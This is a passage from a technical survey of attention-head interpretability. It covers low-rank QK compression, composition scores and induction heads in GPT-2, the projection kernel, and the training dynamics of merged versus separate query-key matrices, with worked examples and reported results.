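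They also report that the score identifies layers that can lose many slices with little effect on performance. On another set of questions, heads in layers 8–11 of RoBERTa-base kept an average of 29 of their 64 slices, and F1 fell only from 83.01 to 82.85. But in ViT-B, cutting layers 3–5 gave almost the same accuracy as cutting the recommended layers 6–8 (77.92% against 77.94%) and saved more computation. The score's use for choosing layers is therefore less well supported than its use for ranking slices.

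Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A3*, choose new directions instead of ranking the old ones. They look for the matrix $\widetilde W$ of rank $r$ that changes the scores least, on average, over a set of sample inputs. Let $R_x$ and $R_y$ be the averages of $xx^\top$ over destinations and $yy^\top$ over sources. The best choice is

$$
\widetilde W = R_x^{-1/2}\; \text{SVD}_r\!\left(R_x^{1/2}\, W_{QK}\, R_y^{1/2}\right) R_y^{-1/2} ,
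$$

where $\text{SVD}_r$ keeps the $r$ largest slices. The square roots stretch each direction according to how much the inputs use it, and the inverses undo the stretching after the cut.

Suppose the small head's inputs have independent coordinates with typical sizes 3, 1 and 1. The matrix inside the SVD is then

$$
\begin{bmatrix}3&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}
\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0&2&0\\1&0&0\end{bmatrix}
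\begin{bmatrix}3&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}
= \begin{bmatrix}9&0&0\\0&2&0\\3&0&0\end{bmatrix} .
$$

In the section on singular directions, the strongest slice of this same matrix depended on whether one put a normalisation gain in the weights or in the vectors. Weighting by data removes this dependence, one of the main weaknesses of a plain SVD, because any rescaling of the stream changes $R_x$ and $R_y$ to match.

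Llama 3.1 70B had a perplexity of 4.69 after Wong and colleagues compressed it, compared with 7.87 for the best earlier method at the same savings in memory and computation. They also compressed the OV products and MLP layers, so this figure does not measure how well the QK step works alone.

Neither measure quite matches what softmax uses. Attention depends on differences between sources for one destination, so a slice matters if its component varies between sources and is not zero at the destination. It doesn't need to vary between destinations:

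| Components along a slice | Effect on attention | Importance in *SVD-Attention* | Weight in *A3* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary on both sides | Yes | Positive | Positive |
| The same for all sources | None | Zero | Positive |
| The same for all destinations, but vary between sources | Yes | Zero | Positive |

The case in the last row is a risk for *SVD-Attention*. A head with a nearly constant query can still strongly prefer certain sources, such as attention sinks, yet that slice would score as useless. *A3* has the opposite problem because it preserves constants that softmax cancels. Subtracting the mean from the source vectors but not from the destination vectors would avoid both problems.

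RoPE adds another difficulty. For Llama 2 7B, Sanyal and colleagues decompose the query-key product at distance 0, replace $W_Q$ and $W_K$ with factors from the SVD, and apply the usual rotation. They argue that the error cannot grow with distance because a rotation preserves length. That argument requires the new queries and keys to be close to the old ones in the same coordinates, which SVD factors do not ensure. Perplexity rose only from 5.47 to 5.58 when they truncated the product in layers 8–11, but this increase reflects both the truncation and the change of factors, so it cannot be used to determine how many slices those heads need.

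### What data add to the weights

| Method | Source of the directions | What remains unexplained | Number of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues | Autoencoders trained on the residual stream | Error terms | Every pair of active features |
| Lee and colleagues | Prompts that vary a chosen feature | The score outside the chosen subspaces | One subspace per feature |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | Training on the model's outputs | Leftover weights and unimportant pieces | 720 pairs in the layer they studied |
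| Sanyal and colleagues | SVD, ranked by the inputs' variance | Discarded slices | At most $d_\text{head}$ |
| Wong and colleagues | SVD, after weighting by the inputs | Discarded slices | The chosen rank |

The first three methods can produce a statement such as "this head attends from a colour to an object it fits". A plain SVD can do this only when a singular direction happens to match a feature. The last two methods don't name features, but they show which parts of the product are worth naming, and they depend less on the data. In RoBERTa-base, increasing the sample from 100 to 19,548 examples changed the F1 score of the recommended layers by no more than 0.25, and the order of the layer groups stayed the same when Sanyal and colleagues tested on a different set of questions.

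Names depend more on the sample. An autoencoder will miss a feature that never occurs in its training text, and the feature's contribution will appear in the error terms. With contrastive covariances, a feature that nobody thought to test stays in the unexplained part of the score. The head can still respond to such a feature, so finding no suspicious pairs is weak evidence that it has no other function.

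Softmax affects the interpretation of all these terms. If a term adds a small amount $c_j$ to the scaled score of each source $j$, the attention weight $A_j$ changes by approximately

$$
A_j \left(c_j - \sum_m A_m c_m\right) .
$$

A term therefore has little effect on a source's attention weight if the term is similar for all the sources that receive attention, or if the weight is already close to 0 or 1. Suppose there are two sources, and the first has a scaled score 7 higher than the second. The first source's weight is 0.999, and removing a term that contributes 2 of the 7 lowers it only to 0.993. If the difference were 2, removing the same term would lower the weight from 0.88 to 0.50.

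Sorting feature pairs by this change instead of raw size would remove many irrelevant entries. ACC++, Franco and colleagues' method for tracing single prompts, already does something similar with singular directions. For a term that is not small, one can subtract it from every source's score, reapply the softmax and compare the two attention patterns.

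## Measuring how heads feed one another

From the second layer on, a head reads a residual stream that contains the outputs of earlier heads. Two heads compose when the later one uses the earlier one's output. Multiplying the earlier head's OV product by the later head's QK or OV product gives a measure of how strongly the two could compose.

### Three kinds of composition

Call the earlier head $a$ and the later one $b$. Head $a$ adds the vector $o_i = W_{OV}^a \sum_m A^a_{im}\, x_m$ to the stream at position $i$. With normalisation, MLP layers and other heads set aside, the score that head $b$ computes is

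$$
(x_i + o_i)^\top W_{QK}^b (x_j + o_j) = x_i^\top W_{QK}^b x_j + o_i^\top W_{QK}^b x_j + x_i^\top W_{QK}^b\, o_j + o_i^\top W_{QK}^b\, o_j .
$$

In the term with only $o_i$, the earlier head has changed the query, and Elhage and colleagues call this Q-composition. The term with only $o_j$ is K-composition. In V-composition, $o_j$ passes through $W_{OV}^b$ and changes what head $b$ moves. Substituting the formula for $o$ puts a different matrix between the token vectors in each case:

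| Kind | What the earlier head changes | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Query | What the later head looks for | $(W_{QK}^b)^\top W_{OV}^a$ |
| Key | Which sources match | $W_{QK}^b W_{OV}^a$ |
| Value | What the later head moves | $W_{OV}^b W_{OV}^a$ |

The composition score is the Frobenius norm of this matrix divided by the norms of its two parts. For keys it is

$$
\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^b W_{OV}^a \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^b \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^a \rVert_F} .
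$$

Let the small head from the earlier sections be head $b$, and let head $a$ read the third coordinate, halve it and write the result to the first. The key score is then $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$ and the query score is $1/\sqrt6 \approx 0.41$. If head $a$ wrote to the third coordinate instead, the key score would be 0, because head $b$'s attention scores do not depend on that coordinate of its sources.

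### Baselines and normalisation

The score lies between 0 and 1, but unrelated heads do not score 0. If two heads' directions are random relative to each other, the mean squared score is $1/d_\text{model}$, because that is the average squared cosine between a random direction and a fixed one. In GPT-2 small, this gives a typical score of about 0.036. To correct for this, Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices with the same shapes.

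The top of the scale is also misleading, because two heads can score 1 only if each uses a single direction. If head $b$ reads exactly the 64 directions that head $a$ writes, and all the singular values are equal, the score is $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$.

The composition score leaves out the per-token division by $\sigma$, which makes scores from different layers hard to compare. If $\sigma$ is 2 before layer 3 and 8 before layer 10, the same write has four times as much effect on a head in layer 3, yet the two connections can have the same score. The score also divides out the overall strength of each head, so a head that hardly writes anything can score highly.

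Yamagiwa and colleagues found further problems with the scores in GPT-2 small. Folding and centring the weights changed the scores substantially. The norms of the QK products fall with depth, while those of the OV products rise. Value scores also tended to be lower where the denominator was larger (a rank correlation of −0.39).

### Two heads that act as one

V-composition produces a combined head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. The part of head $b$'s output that comes from head $a$ is

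$$
\sum_j A^b_{ij}\, W_{OV}^b\, o_j = \sum_m (A^b A^a)_{im}\; W_{OV}^b W_{OV}^a\, x_m .
$$

This has the same form as the output of a single head, with the attention pattern $A^b A^a$ and the OV product $W_{OV}^b W_{OV}^a$. The rows of $A^b A^a$ are non-negative and sum to 1, as in any attention pattern. If both heads put 90% of their attention on the previous token, the combined head puts 81% on the token two back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and they suggest that combined heads may already do this. Q- and K-composition do not reduce to a single head, because the earlier head's output passes through the later head's softmax.

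GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers and 380,160 triples, so combined heads could matter together even if each one is weak. Elhage and colleagues tested this in a two-layer model without MLP layers. They recorded its attention patterns and kept them fixed in later runs. In one run, they saved each head's output but added zeros to the residual stream in its place, so every head received only token embeddings. In the next run, they added the saved outputs to the stream, which include each head's individual effect but nothing passed from one head to another. This run's loss was close to the full model's, so the combined heads made little difference. Because the patterns were fixed, the test does not measure the effect of Q- or K-composition. Elhage and colleagues also suspected that combined heads matter more in larger models.

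### Induction heads

The best-understood case of composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose the tokeniser splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the name has already appeared once. When "D" appears again, the induction head attends to the earlier "urs" and raises the logit for "urs".

No single head can do this by comparing tokens, because "urs" does not resemble "D". It takes two heads:

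1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from "urs" back to "D" and writes information about "D" into the stream at "urs".
2. The induction head makes its query from the current "D" and its keys partly from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at "urs" therefore matches.
3. The induction head's OV product copies the token it attends to, which is "urs".

Step 2 is K-composition, which adds $t_i^\top W_E^\top W_{QK}^b W_{OV}^a W_E\, t_{j-1}$ to the score of source $j$. For the head to work, the table $W_E^\top W_{QK}^b W_{OV}^a W_E$ has to match each token with itself.

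The two heads of the earlier example can do this. Let "A" have the embedding $(0,0,1)$, "B" $(0,0,-1)$ and a start marker $(0,0,0)$, and let head $a$ attend only to the previous token. The text is "A B B A" after the start marker, and the last "A" is the destination:

| Source | Start | A | B | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate, written by head $a$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
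| Score from K-composition | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Score from both sides together | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total score | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The highest score goes to the "B" that followed the earlier "A". Without head $a$, all the scores would be zero. The third row comes from the term in which head $a$ has changed both the query and the key. None of the three composition scores measures this term, which here works against the match.

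Elhage and colleagues checked the theory in the weights of their two-layer model. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues both in the OV table, as copying requires, and in the QK table built through the previous-token head, as matching requires. They had first picked out these heads for their high K-composition, but that did not guarantee positive eigenvalues. K-composition is measured by a norm, which has no sign, so a large product could have had negative eigenvalues.

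*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) measures matching more directly, by scoring the strength of the diagonal entries of $W_{QK}^b W_{OV}^a$. This score comes closer than a norm to measuring what an induction head requires, but the diagonal depends on the choice of coordinates for the residual stream unless one multiplies in the embeddings.

The behavioural test used a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so the model could not rely on what it had learned about which words tend to follow which. On the repeats, the induction heads still attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one. This rules out the simpler explanation that the heads attend to tokens that could plausibly come next, as copying heads in one-layer models do.

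*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes how an induction head can also be built with Q-composition instead of K-composition. A duplicate-token head attends from the current token to its earlier occurrence and copies the position embedding found there. The induction head uses this position in its query to attend to the token after the earlier occurrence. This requires position embeddings in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has but models with RoPE do not. The two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues also kept positions out of the stream, so it could not have used this version.

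### The 2021 error

The original figure of composition scores for the two-layer model showed significant K-composition between the previous-token head in the first layer and several second-layer heads, but no significant Q- or V-composition. Elhage and colleagues concluded that most heads did not compose and acted as a collection of skip-trigrams.

The figure was wrong. They had written a library for long chains of low-rank matrices that saved time by moving factors from one end of a chain to the other. This is valid for traces and eigenvalues, but the library also did it for Frobenius norms, which generally change, as an earlier section showed with numbers. They suggest that whoever wrote the code may have carried the eigenvalue rule over to singular values, which determine the norm. For K-composition, the library should have computed

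$$
\lVert (W_Q^b)^\top W_K^b\, W_O^a W_V^a \rVert_F ,
$$

but it computed one of these instead:

$$
\lVert W_K^b\, W_O^a W_V^a\, (W_Q^b)^\top \rVert_F \qquad\text{or}\qquad \lVert W_V^a\, (W_Q^b)^\top W_K^b\, W_O^a \rVert_F .
$$

$W_V^a$ and $(W_Q^b)^\top$ are adjacent factors in these expressions, so the result depends on whether head $a$ reads the same directions that head $b$ uses for its queries. An induction head needs this overlap because it compares the current token with a token that the previous-token head has copied. The faulty measure therefore responded strongly to induction heads and filtered out most other composition.

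In the small example, suppose head $a$ reads the direction $(1,0,-1)/\sqrt2$ instead of the third coordinate. The correct key score is still 0.58, because head $a$ writes to the same place with the same strength. The faulty calculation gives 0, because the small head's queries do not depend on that direction. The faulty norms also depend on how each head's products are factored.

The corrected figure still shows K-composition with the previous-token head, but also more composition elsewhere. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. This makes sense, since matching several preceding tokens is more reliable than matching one, and the researchers had seen similar circuits in other models. The correction contradicts the claim that the model contains almost no other composition. It does not change the account of induction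 heads, because the mistake affected only this figure, and the tests with eigenvalues, random tokens and frozen attention patterns did not use these norms.

### Narrow channels in GPT-2

The composition score works much less well in larger models. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) applied it to pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier research had shown to interact during indirect object identification. These pairs did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

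They attribute this to heads communicating through only one or two directions, whose signal is obscured by the other 60 or so. So they split the earlier head's OV product into its singular slices and computed a composition score for each. They focused on four inhibition heads, which keep a later "mover" head, 9.9, from copying the repeated name. In inhibition head 8.6, slice 2 (counting from zero) scored five standard deviations above the average slice. Duplicate-token head 3.0 passed information to the values of inhibition head 7.9 mainly through two slices. But they found no such outlier for K-composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, so heads may not generally communicate through such narrow channels.

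To test whether the model uses these channels, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value at a time to zero. They measured inhibition as the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Removing the highest-scoring slice from one head usually lowered this measure by 7–14%, though it had little effect in head 7.3. The measure fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept only the highest-scoring slice in each inhibition head, and to 0.04 when they kept only the slice with the largest singular value, so the composition score selected slices much better than singular value size alone.

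They also replaced a head's output with a multiple of a slice's output direction, which bypasses the head's own attention. Moving one way along a direction from head 8.10 shifted the mover head's attention away from the first name in the text, and moving the other way shifted it away from the second, whatever the names were. Directions from random heads and other slices did not have this effect. The channel therefore carries the position of a name in the list rather than the name itself.

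An intervention on a subspace can change a model's output by a route the model does not normally use. To address this, Merullo and colleagues swapped the signal in the inhibition channel between minimally different prompts. The swap removed 97.5% of the difference between the two names' logits and changed the answer in 35% of cases. On the same two measures, an earlier study had reported −8% and 0% for a baseline, and 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction optimised for the task. The direction found from the weights alone was thus nearly as effective as one found by training on the behaviour, though most answers did not change.

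### Recalling items from a list

If the channel indexes items by position, it may not have enough capacity for long lists. To test this, Merullo and colleagues created a task in which the prompt lists some objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must name the missing one. They used 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small gets worse as the list grows and tends to choose the last object.

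With more than two objects, moving along a single direction could make the mover head attend only to the first or last object. The researchers therefore varied three inhibition slices together and recorded which object the mover head attended to at each point on a grid. The three-dimensional space divided into regions, one for each position in the list. As the list grew, the regions became narrower, and at around nine or ten objects they began to break up.

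Setting the three slices to values from the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four.

This intervention requires knowing where the answer is, so it cannot be used to improve the model in practice. It shows that the mover head can use a better signal when it receives one, and that the inhibition heads usually fail to provide it. It is weaker evidence that the channel's capacity causes the errors, since the model could also fail earlier, when working out which object is missing. Models of up to 6.9 billion parameters also got worse on longer lists, but more slowly, and the researchers did not establish whether these models use the same mechanism.

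### The projection kernel

The projection kernel, a measure of overlap between subspaces that Hamm and Lee described in 2008, ignores strength altogether. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied it to attention heads in January 2026. They use it to compare the subspace that head $a$ writes to, given by $W_O^a$, with the subspace that head $b$ reads through $W_Q^b$, $W_K^b$ or $W_V^b$. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the kernel is

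$$
\text{PK} = \lVert V^\top U \rVert_F^2 = \sum_k \cos^2\theta_k .
$$

The $\theta_k$ are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, the next is the smallest among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The kernel is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and $d_\text{head}$ for identical ones. If the subspaces share some directions and are otherwise perpendicular, it equals the number of shared directions.

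Taking the columns of $U$ and $V$ to be singular directions makes the difference from the composition score (CS) clear:

$$
\text{PK} = \sum_{k,l} (v_k^\top u_l)^2, \qquad
\text{CS}^2 = \sum_{k,l} \frac{(\sigma_k^b)^2}{\sum_r (\sigma_r^b)^2}\, \frac{(\sigma_l^a)^2}{\sum_r (\sigma_r^a)^2}\, (v_k^\top u_l)^2 .
$$

The composition score and the kernel both add up the same squared cosines, 4,096 of them for a pair of heads in GPT-2 small. The composition score weights them by squared singular values, so for many high-scoring pairs a few dozen terms or fewer make up most of the total. The kernel weights them equally. Factoring the same weight product differently does not change the kernel, provided the matrices have full rank. The kernel also avoids the problem that RoPE creates for the QK product, because it uses $W_Q$ or $W_K$ alone, and rotating a query does not change which directions $W_Q$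 reads.

For random subspaces, the kernel approximately follows a normal distribution with mean $d_\text{head}^2/d_\text{model}$. With GPT-2 small's dimensions, the mean is 5.33 and the standard deviation is about 0.11. Real heads do not fit this baseline well. Even the pairing of matrices closest to it had a noticeably different spread, and Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against using the baseline for significance tests.

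In a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, the kernel identified the two connections from previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for only one of these connections and was noisier elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, some of the strongest kernel connections were from inhibition head 8.10 to the queries of several name-copying heads, and from previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 to the keys of induction heads.

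The two measures agree on most pairs, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, which are the ones a researcher would examine, the correlations are between −0.25 and 0.19.

To compare the measures, Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled 36 of the 144 heads with a known class, such as induction or inhibition. They ranked all 9,504 pairs by each measure and used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well the top pairs picked out labelled heads. A random ranking would score about 0.25.

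| Measure | Query | Key | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Composition score from single factors, such as $W_Q$ and $W_O$ | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity are general measures of how alike two matrices are. The composition score barely beats chance on average, while the kernel is clearly better for queries and keys but not for values. Replacing the merged products with single factors accounts for only a small part of the difference, so most of the kernel's advantage comes from ignoring the singular values. The kernel also averaged higher than the composition score in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against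 0.190).

In this test, a pair counts in a measure's favour if its heads have labels, even if they never interact, so the test shows how well a measure finds heads rather than connections. Some established connections, such as those from duplicate-token heads to the keys of inhibition heads, are not among the kernel's 30 strongest for each kind of composition. Equal weighting also has a drawback, because a direction that a head hardly uses counts as much as its main one. If two heads communicate through a single direction, as Merullo and colleagues found, scoring the slices separately should locate that direction better than either total.

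### Overlap without use

All these measures show what a later head could read if the earlier head wrote it. In the two-token example, the query score is 0.41, but the term from Q-composition alone is zero for every pair of tokens because the embeddings never use the source coordinate that this term needs. K-composition produces the match, even though the key score of 0.58 equals the level expected by chance in three dimensions.

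In real models, the score can also differ from the earlier head's actual influence for other reasons. A Frobenius norm describes the average effect on inputs spread evenly in all directions, which real residual-stream vectors are not. The earlier head may spend most of its attention on an attention sink and write little. If it writes the same vector at every source position, the later head's softmax cancels the effect on the keys. Another component may erase the information before the later head reads it. A low score can also mislead, because the earlier head can influence the later one through an MLP layer, which none of these products includes.

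Activation tests can determine whether a connection matters on particular texts. To test K-composition, one subtracts the earlier head's output from the vectors the later head uses to compute its keys, leaves its queries and values unchanged, and measures the change in attention or in the prediction. Adhikari used targeted ablations of this kind to find out which kinds of composition a two-layer model relied on for indirect object identification. Gradient-based shortcuts are riskier. Elhage and colleagues point out that when an induction head attends to one token with near certainty, its softmax is saturated and the gradient with respect to the key is tiny, so the token that made the match possible appears unimportant.

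A strong connection in the weights can have little effect when the model runs, as head 8.3 of GPT-2 small shows. When Merullo and colleagues searched all the earlier layers for connections to the queries of mover head 9.9, the leading slice of head 8.3 had the highest composition score, above every known inhibition head. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. It gave about 35% of its attention to a noun that suited the verb, as in "book" after "reading", and about 5% to one that did not. But removing the slice changed the inhibition measure by less than 0.01. On ordinary web text, adding a very large multiple of the slice's direction to the residual stream raised the mover head's attention to the word head 8.3 had attended to from only 9% to 12% on average, and the effect varied between examples.

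## Merged matrices in the study of training

Theorists who study how attention learns often merge the query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, into one matrix $W$ and train $W$ directly. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 theoretical papers that do this. Merging simplifies the mathematics because it makes the attention score linear in the trained weights. But a model with merged matrices can learn differently from one with separate matrices, even when both can compute exactly the same functions.

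### Two gradients for the same product

Suppose the loss depends on the query and key weights only through $W = W_Q^\top W_K$, and let $G$ now stand for the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$. (Earlier sections used $G$ for a change of factors.) By the chain rule, the gradients for the two factors are

$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_Q} = W_K G^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_K} = W_Q\, G .
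$$

With learning rate $\eta$, a gradient step on the merged matrix changes $W$ by $-\eta G$. A step on the factors changes their product by

$$
-\eta\left(W_Q^\top W_Q\, G + G\, W_K^\top W_K\right) + \eta^2\, G W^\top G .
$$

The last term is tiny when the steps are small. Theorists usually remove it by studying gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps.

In the small head, suppose the loss falls as the score of the source $y = (1,0,1)$ for the destination $x = (1,1,0)$ rises, so that $G = -x y^\top$. The initial rate at which training raises this score depends on which weights it adjusts:

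| Trained weights | Rate of increase in the score |
|---|---|
| Merged matrix | 4 |
| Original factors | 6 |
| Factors from the SVD | 8.24 |
| Factors rescaled by $\text{diag}(10,\,0.1)$ | 200.04 |

All four versions have the same QK product and the same $G$. For separate factors, the rate is $\lVert W_Q x\rVert^2 \lVert y\rVert^2 + \lVert x\rVert^2 \lVert W_K y\rVert^2$, which depends on the lengths of the query and the key.

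Merged training also removes the rank limit. After one merged step, the small head's matrix has determinant $-2\eta$, so its rank rises from 2 to 3 and no factors with $d_\text{head} = 2$ can produce it.

Training a merged matrix differs most from training its two factors when the weights start at zero. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both zero, both of their gradients are zero whatever $G$ is, so neither matrix changes. A merged matrix at zero still moves by $-\eta G$. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) analyses a one-layer model whose merged QK matrix starts at zero. If that model had separate factors that both started at zero, its attention would stay uniform. Real models start from random factors, but if these are small, training can take a long time to move away from zero.

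### What stays fixed during training

Under gradient flow, separate training never changes the matrix

$$
W_Q W_Q^\top - W_K W_K^\top ,
$$

because both terms change at the same rate, $-(W_Q G W_K^\top + W_K G^\top W_Q^\top)$. For the small head it is $\text{diag}(2,1) - \text{diag}(1,4) = \text{diag}(1,-3)$, and it keeps this value on any training data.

This conserved quantity is related to the freedom to change the factors without changing their product, but Nguyen and Montúfar show that there can be more of these symmetries than conserved quantities. Stretching the head's internal coordinates corresponds to a conserved quantity, but rotating them does not. With $d_\text{head} = 64$, the query and key factors can change in 4,096 independent directions without changing their product, while only 2,080 numbers are conserved, the entries on and above the diagonal of the matrix shown earlier.

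In grouped-query attention, the sum of $W_Q W_Q^\top$ over the heads in a group replaces the first term. So if all the weights start very small, the squared norm of the shared key matrix stays close to the sum of the squared norms of the group's query matrices.

Ordinary training only approximates gradient flow. When Nguyen and Montúfar trained a language model with stochastic gradient descent, the conserved quantities could stay roughly constant while the model learned, but some drifted in long runs. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, drives the otherwise conserved difference toward zero. If it adds $-\lambda W_Q$ and $-\lambda W_K$ to the two flows, the difference decays as $e^{-2\lambda t}$. This may be one reason Kim found nearly equal norms for paired matrices in public models, although similar initial scales could also explain it.

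When the difference is zero, the factors are balanced, and the product follows a rule that no longer mentions them:

$$
\frac{dW}{dt} = -\left[(W W^\top)^{1/2}\, G + G\,(W^\top W)^{1/2}\right].
$$

In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) derive this rule for full-size query and key matrices, and a matching rule for the OV product. The algebra also works for thinner matrices.

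In terms of the singular directions of $W$, the rule multiplies the part of the gradient that links destination direction $u_k$ to source direction $v_l$ by $\sigma_k + \sigma_l$. Strong slices therefore learn faster. For the small head with balanced factors, the multiplier is 4 for the stronger slice and 2.83 for the weaker one. It is 0 when the head uses neither direction, so the rank cannot grow. Merged training instead scales the gradient equally for every pair of directions.

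Doubling $W$ doubles all these multipliers. Vashisht and Ramaswamy therefore describe separate training as close to merged training with a learning rate that increases over time. This description matches the overall speed, but a single learning rate cannot multiply one slice by 4 and another by 2.83.

### One drop in the loss or several

Zhang and colleagues compared merged and separate training on an in-context learning task, where the model has to learn from examples in its input without changing its weights. Each sequence contains pairs $(x_n, y_n)$ with $y_n = w^\top x_n$, and the vector $w$ is different in every sequence. The model has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. Zhang and colleagues removed the softmax, which made the training equations tractable.

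With merged weights, the training dynamics have two kinds of fixed point, an unstable one at zero and the best solution. When training starts from small weights, the loss stays on a plateau and then drops once.

With separate query and key matrices of rank one, the model can stall at $2^D$ functions, where $D$ is the length of $x$. At each of these, it has learned some subset of the principal directions of the inputs. When training starts from small weights, the model passes through $D+1$ of these functions and learns the directions in order of their variance. At each drop in the loss, the query and key weights of one head align with a new direction.

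In one experiment, the inputs had four principal directions with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each sequence had 31 examples. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives plateaus at losses of 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21, and a final loss of 0.14. Six simulated runs matched these levels well. The time to learn a direction is inversely proportional to the square of its variance, so the last direction takes about 16 times as long as the first.

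The merged model and the model with separate matrices eventually reach the same solution, which is approximately least-squares regression. If training stops early, though, the separate model may have learned regression on only the first few principal directions, a stage that the merged model skips. A theorem about the final solution of merged training can therefore apply to separate training even when a theorem about the order of learning does not.

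The contrast also depends on the rank of the heads. With eight input directions, rank-one heads produced eight plateaus, rank-two heads four, and rank-four heads two. All the query-key pairs in a head share one value weight, and once that weight has grown, the remaining pairs learn quickly. By the same pattern, rank-eight heads would have only the initial plateau, like the merged model. Heads in language models have ranks of up to 64 or 128, but they have far more than eight things to learn, so the experiment can't be used to predict how visible the plateaus would be in those models.

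With the softmax added back, the loss still dropped once for merged weights and several times for separate rank-one weights. Larger initial weights shortened the plateaus, and at the largest scale both loss curves fell smoothly from the start. Zhang and colleagues note that the initial weights used in practice often lie between these extremes.

### Too little data to determine the matrix

Li, Bai and Huang (2025) defend merging more directly in *Spin glass model of in-context learning*, which applies methods from the physics of disordered magnets to the same kind of regression task. They fixed the value matrix as the identity, gave $x$ 20 dimensions, and trained merged and separate models without weight decay. The separate matrices were full size, so a rank limit did not affect the result.

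The outcome depended on the number of training sequences. In this model the prediction is linear in $W$, so each sequence gives one linear equation for the 420 entries of $W$ that affect predictions. With 720 sequences, the equations determine the matrix. Both models then learned nearly the same diagonal structure, which is the correct solution. The separate model converged slightly faster on the test tasks.

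With 120 sequences, many matrices fit the training data. Neither model learned the correct structure, but the separate model ended with a lower test error. A preference for low rank does not obviously explain this, because the correct matrix acts as the identity on $x$ and so has full rank.

Li and colleagues conclude that the comparison justifies their merged model, and they state in the main text that the two schemes perform equally well. Their results support this only when there is enough data.

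### The same predictions with different attention

Models with merged matrices and models with separate ones may attend to different tokens even when they predict equally well. Vashisht and Ramaswamy trained four versions of a one-layer model, merging the query-key pair, the output-value pair, both pairs, or neither. Their sequences mixed tokens that identified the correct answer with tokens common to all answers.

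All four versions learned to predict the answer with high confidence. In the versions that merged the output and value matrices, attention concentrated on the informative tokens. The version that kept all the matrices separate often gave the right answer with little attention on those tokens.

To explain this, Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed the attention and trained only the output-value weights. With separate matrices, the loss came close to zero even when the informative tokens received 20% of the attention. Sharper attention reduced the loss little beyond about 40%. The merged output-value matrix learned more slowly, so sharper attention kept lowering the loss for longer.

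They then derived growth rates for a simplified task with both pairs merged. Until attention nearly saturates, the scale of the OV matrix grows like $\log t$ and that of the QK matrix like

$$
\frac{\eta_{QK}}{\eta_{OV}}\,(\log t)^2 ,
$$

where $\eta_{QK}$ and $\eta_{OV}$ are their learning rates. The theorem starts with both matrices at zero, where balanced factors could never begin to learn, so it does not carry over directly to separate training.

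Experiments on real text support the broader claim that relative learning speed affects attention. Vashisht and Ramaswamy raised only the learning rate of the query and key weights:

| Task | Increase in query-key learning rate | Test score | Examples with most attention on relevant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 20 times | 56.11 → 56.86 | 12.65% → 42.95% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 100 times | 92.43 → 93.41 | 41.67% → 76.85% |
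| Hate-speech detection (HateXplain) | 30 times | 55.74 → 56.90 | 0% → 43.5% |

The question-answering model had six layers and the others had one. The effect was much smaller in deeper hate-speech models, where the last figure rose from 4.54% to 9.86% with two layers and from 8.89% to 12.89% with four. These experiments changed learning rates and did not merge any matrices, so they support the proposed mechanism but do not measure the effect of merging on real text. They also show that matching test scores are poor evidence that two models have learned similar QK products.

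### Weight decay and low rank

Weight decay also has a different effect on a merged matrix. On separate factors it corresponds to adding the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\lVert W_Q\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_K\rVert_F^2)$ to the loss. Many pairs of factors give the same product, and the cheapest pair satisfies

$$
\min_{W_Q^\top W_K = W}\ \tfrac12\left(\lVert W_Q\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_K\rVert_F^2\right) = \sum_k \sigma_k .
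$$

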